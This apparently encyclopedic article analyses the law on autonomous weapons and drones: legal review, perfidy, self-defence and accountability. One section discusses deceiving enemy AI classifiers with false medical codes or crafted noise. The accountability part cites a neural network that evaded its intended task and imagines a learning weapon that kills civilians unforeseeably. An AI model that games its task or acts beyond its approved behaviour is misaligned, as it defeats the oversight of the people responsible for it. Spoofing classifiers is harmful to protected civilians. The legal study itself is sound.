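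The most serious failure in target recognition is picking the wrong target. If experience shows that a 90 per cent match reliably identifies an enemy vehicle, but the system reports an 81 per cent match, accepting it risks hitting a civilian and rejecting it risks letting an enemy escape. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If a person checks each target independently, more false alarms are acceptable.

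The article notes that munitions makers may aim for 95 per cent of their weapons to explode properly, and equates this with an autonomous weapon that fires at an unlawful target one time in twenty. The proportion of unlawful targets could be far higher, because it depends on how many civilians are present. For example, software might recognise 95 per cent of tanks and mistake 5 per cent of civilian lorries for tanks. On a road with 20 tanks and 1,000 lorries, it would pick out 19 tanks and 50 lorries, so nearly three-quarters of its targets would be civilian. A reviewer therefore needs to know where the army will use the weapon as well as its error rate.

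Backstrom and Henderson want lawyers to take part before testing begins, by turning legal concerns into things that engineers can measure. This also helps when a weapon's details are secret, since armed forces often restrict them to a few people and a manufacturer may refuse to show a buyer its software. A lawyer who is not allowed to see the design can still set a limit on how often the weapon may confuse a bus with an army truck, and engineers with access can report whether it meets that limit. They take Backstrom's industry as a model because leading carmakers assign responsibility for every component, while the American military often had no single manager responsible for how several connected systems worked together.

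Their final suggestion is less convincing. They propose sets of equations that would decide whether to accept a target by combining sensor error, reliability and civilian risk with the expected military advantage. But earlier in the article they liken weighing that advantage against civilian harm to comparing apples and oranges, and they do not explain how an equation could do it.

They also quote a United States Air Force study that identified a limit to all such testing. A highly adaptive system can meet so many situations that engineers can test only a tiny fraction of them. The study concluded that nobody could certify such systems with the methods of the time, except for fairly trivial tasks. The difficulty remains with modern AI, which Buchan describes as a "black box" because even its developers cannot always explain why it acts as it does.

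### Weapons that keep learning after approval

Backstrom and Henderson recommended first using an autonomous system with a human approving each shot, and analysing the results after every mission. They also wanted lawyers to supply criteria for testing the weapon once it was in service. They did not say when a weapon that had changed itself would need a new review, although their comparison with promotion implies that a promoted system would differ from the one reviewers first approved.

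Copeland, an Australian army officer, argues in his thesis that the traditional review cannot determine whether an autonomous weapon is lawful, because it does not examine the rules on targeting in detail. He adds a "functional review" of each task that the weapon performs under those rules. He also spreads the process over the weapon's life, with lawyers first informing the designers of the state's obligations, then determining before use whether the weapon is lawful, and finally monitoring it in service. Much of this is in the 2012 article, but Copeland turns its suggestions about testing into stages of the legal process.

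Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them, so a repeat review comes too late if the weapon has already acted in battle on what it has learned since the last one. Each review would have to cover everything the weapon might plausibly learn before the next, which is possible only if engineers limit what it can learn. A missile that finds a search pattern that uses less fuel would probably need no new review, but one that learns to accept weaker evidence that a vehicle is military certainly would. The simplest solution is to stop the weapon from learning before it goes into service, and to review each retrained version as a modified weapon. The weapon then cannot adapt during a battle, but everyone knows which version the lawyers approved.

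Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call legal reviews a critical safeguard but note that few states conduct them and that standard methods are lacking. Australia has tried to improve this through three meetings of experts. The Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024), by Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski, describes the first, held in Sydney in March 2023. The meeting produced a list of 30 elements of possible good practice and identified open problems, including which changes to a weapon require another review and where a review ends and a legal officer's advice on operations begins.

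Copeland chaired the second meeting, which experts from eight states attended in Sydney in April 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) lists multidisciplinary reviews and the role of industry among its themes, both of which Backstrom and Henderson had raised twelve years before. At the third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, officials again compared national practices, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The meetings were for sharing methods, and their reports do not bind any state.

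A treaty could set firmer limits. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict. Such a ban could well cover a weapon that keeps learning without limits. In November, however, the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Even if they agree later, each state will still need a weapons review to decide which of its own weapons the ban covers.

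## His work on drones, deception and responsibility for attacks

In October 2014 the Australian Senate asked one of its committees to examine how the defence force might use unmanned aircraft, vessels and vehicles, and Henderson sent the committee a written submission. *Legal issues*, a chapter of the committee's 2015 report, quotes his central claim that "there is no legally significant difference" between manned and unmanned systems. He warned that if lawyers find a limit on how armed forces may use drones, the same limit will on its face apply to aircraft with pilots aboard. In his other writing, however, he found several questions whose answers change when there is no pilot aboard.

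### What the committee heard

Henderson also argued that drones could make the law easier to obey. Crews can use them to watch a target for a long time, which helps to distinguish fighters from civilians. Because the crews are in no danger, they may also be less likely to use greater force. But crews can misread what they see. In February 2010 an American drone crew followed three vehicles for more than three hours in Uruzgan, the Afghan province where most Australian troops served, and mistook the passengers for fighters. American helicopters then attacked, killing as many as 23 civilians.

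Much of the contrary evidence was about politics and ethics. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Defence policy issues*, several contributors feared that leaders would go to war more readily if their own forces faced no risk. The Human Rights Law Centre complained of an "accountability vacuum", because governments disclose so little about drone strikes. Enemark's *Armed unmanned aircraft and military ethics* distinguishes killing at no physical risk from killing at reduced risk. These are good reasons for a government to be careful with drones, but none of them points to a rule on attacks that applies differently to drones and bombers.

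The Centre for Military and Security Law at the Australian National University raised the more specific legal problem that an unarmed Australian drone might collect intelligence which a coalition partner then uses in an unlawful strike. Australia could share responsibility as a state, and its personnel could be guilty of aiding a crime. Henderson discussed this problem of divided responsibility in his book. The same problem would arise if a manned aircraft collected the intelligence.

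In the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusion*, the committee recommended that the defence force acquire armed drones when it needed them, and that the government promise to let only defence force personnel operate them. This is consistent with Henderson's warning against finding limits specific to unmanned systems in existing law, because a government can still adopt such limits as policy. The committee was not convinced that existing law was enough for autonomous weapons, and it urged Australia to support international regulation. Australia later chose the MQ-9B armed drone but cancelled the purchase in 2022.

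### Drones flown by intelligence agencies

Henderson had already studied the use of drones by non-military operators. By 2010 the press was reporting that the CIA used armed drones in Pakistan and Yemen, though the American government had not confirmed this. His article *Civilian Intelligence Agencies and the Use of Armed Drones* (2011) covers the law on both when and how a state may use force. The slides from his 2010 Denver talk outline his position.

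Henderson considered that a state might target a person in national self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, even outside an armed conflict. The person would have to pose an imminent threat of death or serious injury that the state could not stop by other means, such as capture. If the person was in another country, that country's government would have to be unable or unwilling to stop the threat. Some lawyers held instead that a state could attack enemy fighters in an armed conflict but otherwise had to act like a police force.

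On this view, a civilian agent who kills in a genuine act of national self-defence commits no international crime, and nobody may lawfully attack the agent in return. Henderson thought it uncertain whether the agent would be immune from prosecution under a country's ordinary criminal law. In a war between states, however, a civilian who fires missiles becomes a lawful target.

An odd consequence, also noted in the slides, is that the law of armed conflict's ban on bullets that expand in the body would not apply to a strike outside an armed conflict. The treatment of bystanders is a more serious difficulty. Henderson reported a suggestion that a test like proportionality should apply to them, but found no clear authority for it. If such a test applied, a state could lawfully kill some bystanders in a country at peace and owe their families no compensation.

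Heyns, Akande and colleagues argue in *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* that a strike must satisfy every body of law that applies to it, including human rights law. A valid claim of self-defence may justify a strike despite the objections of the state where it takes place, but the strike may still violate the rights of the person killed. This approach and Henderson's may often give the same answer about the intended target, because Henderson also requires that capture be impossible. They are more likely to differ over bystanders. Casey-Maslen, in *Pandora's box?*, considers armed drones a major threat to the general ban on force between states. Recognising a category of lawful strikes outside armed conflict adds to that concern.

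The article attracted attention again in June 2014, when the American government released a heavily redacted legal memorandum on killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen. In *Readings*, Anderson (2014) discusses Henderson's article alongside a footnote in the memorandum, according to which involving CIA personnel would not in itself make the operation violate the laws of war.

### Markings, uniforms and disguises

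Under customary law, a military aircraft must carry a visible mark of its nationality and military character before it may attack in a war between states. In a 2011 article on remotely piloted aircraft, Henderson argued that state practice might be moving towards an exception for small unarmed drones. He returned to the point in a 2015 article on perfidy, written with Jordan den Dulk, an army legal officer, and Angeline Lewis, another air force legal officer. They mention the Wasp III, an American drone with a wingspan of 72 centimetres, and the Delfly Micro, which weighs three grams. Nobody on the ground could see a mark on such a small machine in flight. They thought it too early to say whether the exception would cover armed drones, because all of these were still fairly large and carried marks. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since used small armed drones in very large numbers,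 so lawyers now have much more practice to examine.

Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by first inviting, and then betraying, their trust in a protection given by law. The 2015 article divides it into three elements:

- There must be an identifiable act.
- The act must invite the enemy to believe either that the law protects them from attack or that they must protect the attacker.
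- The attacker must intend to betray that belief.

A soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots the men who come to accept his surrender meets all three conditions. If he used the same trick only to blow up an empty truck, it would not be perfidy under Additional Protocol I, because nobody was killed, injured or captured, but it would break a separate rule against misusing the white flag.

Other deceptions are lawful ruses. A warship may fly a false flag, provided it raises its own before opening fire, but it may not pretend to be sinking. The distinction mattered to Australians because of HMAS Sydney, which the German raider Kormoran sank in 1941. For decades, some people believed that Kormoran must have faked a surrender or an emergency to draw Sydney so close. In 2009, a commission of inquiry found no evidence that it had.

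The article applies these rules to the clothes of drone crews. The crew of a properly marked manned aircraft need not wear uniform on board, because being in the aircraft sets them apart from civilians. A drone's crew is never in the aircraft, so Henderson and his co-authors conclude that military crews must wear uniform in a war between states. This applies even to crews working on another continent, because distance limits only the enemy's ability to reach them. Civilian operators cannot commit perfidy by wearing their own clothes, since they are civilians, but they lack a soldier's legal right to take part in the fighting.

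They present the uniform rule as existing law, with two qualifications. The Protocol excuses soldiers from distinguishing themselves in some exceptional situations if they carry their arms openly, though it is hard to see how a drone crew could do that. The law in civil wars is also unclear. They acknowledge the objection that an act can invite an enemy's trust only if it has some connection with that enemy. This objection is strong, because the victim of a drone strike never saw the drone's operator and so cannot have been deceived by the operator's civilian clothes. The better reason for the uniform is soldiers' general duty to distinguish themselves from civilians, which protects the people who live and work around the base.

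A drone disguised as a bird is probably lawful under existing law. Armies have long used animals, including pigeons, and animals have no special protection that the disguise could abuse. An enemy who ignores the drone has mistaken it for a real bird, as can happen with any camouflage. Whether the drone must also carry national markings is unsettled, but the answer is likely to be the same as for other drones of its size. The article applies similar reasoning at sea, where the US Navy had tested GhostSwimmer, a five-foot underwater drone shaped like a fish.

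On land, no rule requires an army to mark its vehicles, though it must not use false markings. An unmarked robot shaped like a mule is therefore lawful. The 2015 article proposes a new rule that a robot with a broadly human shape would have to wear a distinguishing sign, such as its army's uniform, in similar circumstances to a soldier. Otherwise, enemy troops who had met unmarked robots of this kind might start shooting at anyone in civilian clothes who could be one.

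### Deceiving a machine

The article also discusses deception through computers. Suppose an army hacks the enemy's list of targets so that its own headquarters appears as a hospital. Another writer had called this perfidy. Henderson and his co-authors agree only if the headquarters is directly involved in operations to kill, injure or capture the enemy. For a supply headquarters, they doubt that the trick is unlawful at all, unless the false entry uses a protected sign such as the red cross.

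In that example a person might still read the list. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), by Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei, considers a case in which only software is deceived. A convoy of unmanned vehicles broadcasts humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's AI system classifies it as medical and advises against an attack, and a second system accepts the advice. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill the defenders.

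The Protocol refers to leading an adversary to "believe" something, but software may have no beliefs. White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that the law should consider what the signal causes the system to do. If the system holds back an otherwise lawful attack because it has classified the convoy as protected, it has relied on the signal in the relevant sense. They therefore regard deliberate deception of this kind as already unlawful. If it were lawful, the more carefully an army designed its systems to spare ambulances, the easier those systems would be to exploit, and armies would have a reason to make them ignore protective signals.

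This is a convincing reading of the rule's purpose, although no court has adopted it. It is harder to apply when the signal means nothing to a person, as when the enemy's software classifies apparent noise as a medical convoy. The 2015 article distinguishes inviting trust in a legal protection from exploiting an enemy's failure to notice something. By that distinction, noise designed to make the software report an ambulance would be perfidy if the attacker went on to kill someone, while noise designed to make it report an empty road would be camouflage.

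### Self-defence without a pilot

Henderson's remark to the Senate about the restraint of remote operators relates to a question he raised in 2012 about self-defence. Soldiers under fire may shoot back in self-defence, and may kill if nothing less will stop the danger. But when a gunman fires at a drone, its operator is somewhere safe and only the aircraft is in danger, so individual self-defence does not normally justify killing the gunman. It may do so if other people's lives depend on the drone, for example if it is protecting a patrol from an ambush.

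The puzzle matters little during a war. An enemy soldier who fires at a drone is a lawful target anyway, and a civilian who does so is probably taking a direct part in the fighting. It matters more on a peacetime surveillance flight, or when rules of engagement allow a crew to fire only in self-defence. Such incidents may be more common with drones, since Andrew Carr, a contributor to the Senate inquiry, expected countries to be more willing to shoot down unmanned aircraft.

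National self-defence is different because a state may respond to some attacks on its military equipment even if nobody is hurt, though the absence of a crew can still affect what response is proportionate. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

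Henderson's claim to the Senate is therefore right that the same rules apply to drone and manned crews, but those rules can have different results. The law of self-defence may allow a pilot under fire to shoot back but forbid a remote operator to do so. Both crews must be distinguishable from civilians, but on Henderson's own argument only the drone crew needs a uniform to meet that duty. A commander who took "no legally significant difference" to mean that a drone crew may do whatever a manned crew may do would sometimes be wrong.

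### Precautions and the accountability gap

In *Remote and autonomous warfare systems*, Henderson, Liddy and Keane (2017) examine how the precautions in Article 57 might apply to remote and autonomous weapons, and how the people who make or use them may have to answer for the results. They conclude that the law of armed conflict bans neither kind of weapon as such, though some ways of using them would be unlawful. They expect these weapons to change what combatants do, but think lawyers are unlikely to have less work.

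Lawyers disagree about whether a machine may take the precautions itself. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the people who plan and carry out an attack must make the judgements the law requires. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis but does not require a human to do it, and that machines may one day do it as well as people or better. Even if he is right, someone still decides to launch the weapon, and Article 57 applies to that decision. A commander who releases a weapon to search a wide area for six hours must consider far more possible errors than one who orders a bomb dropped on a single building.

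Critics argue that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap, because one may kill civilians unlawfully with nobody to punish for it. The gap arises from what prosecutors must prove. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, explains that the war crime of attacking civilians requires an intention to attack them. Under the International Criminal Court's treaty, proof that a commander knowingly took an unreasonable risk is not enough.

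Some cases are straightforward, and McDougall cites the 2017 chapter as reaching similar conclusions on two of them. An operator who deliberately gives the weapon unlawful targets can be guilty of a war crime. So can a decision-maker who keeps using a weapon after it becomes clear that a programming error makes it attack indiscriminately. An operator with veto power is a harder case, because the weapon may act too fast for anyone to intervene, or the operator may have no other information to check it against.

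McDougall then imagines a weapon that has passed its legal review and that everyone has handled with proper care. It has learned something nobody predicted, and it kills civilians before anyone can stop it. Some lawyers reply that someone must have broken the law in such a case, since it is unlawful to use a weapon whose attacks nobody can foresee. She is not persuaded, because no testing can cover every situation and the law does not require perfection. She mentions a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google built to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back. The network found ways to avoid doing the task as they intended, without being told to.

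She therefore accepts that there can be a gap in criminal responsibility. She lists the 2017 chapter among the works that compare such an accident with the malfunction of an ordinary weapon, which may also kill civilians without anyone committing a war crime. The comparison is fair with regard to guilt, but it is less reassuring about safety because engineers cannot test a learning system as thoroughly as a bomb.

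McDougall denies that the gap is a reason to ban the weapons. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake without committing a war crime, and people don't conclude from this that armies should stop using soldiers. States normally prohibit conduct before making it a crime, so she thinks banning a weapon because the criminal law does not cover its accidents reverses the usual order. If states want someone to be criminally responsible, they can change the law.

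The changes she reviews show how difficult that would be. Some scholars would punish officials who carelessly buy such weapons or commanders who carelessly authorise their use, but this would not help in her hard case, where everyone was careful. Another proposal would make it a crime to bring such weapons into battle at all, which would close the gap but amount to a ban. Her argument succeeds against the claim that the gap alone justifies prohibition. It does not address other reasons for a ban, such as a moral objection to machines deciding whom to kill, and she does not claim that it does.

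Criminal trials are not the only form of accountability, since a state can be responsible for a violation that nobody intended. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) warn that a violation may be hard to trace when many people have shaped the weapon and its use, though the weapon's digital logs might help investigators. They also point out that neglecting the duty to take precautions is not a crime under international law. A careless commander can therefore breach Article 57, the subject of Henderson's chapter, without committing a war crime.

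National law could punish that carelessness, but Australia's experience suggests that this is difficult too. After Australian troops killed five children in a 2009 raid in Afghanistan that involved no autonomous weapons, the office that Henderson later led charged two soldiers with manslaughter. In 2011 a military judge dismissed the charges, ruling that soldiers in combat did not owe civilians the duty of care on which the case depended.
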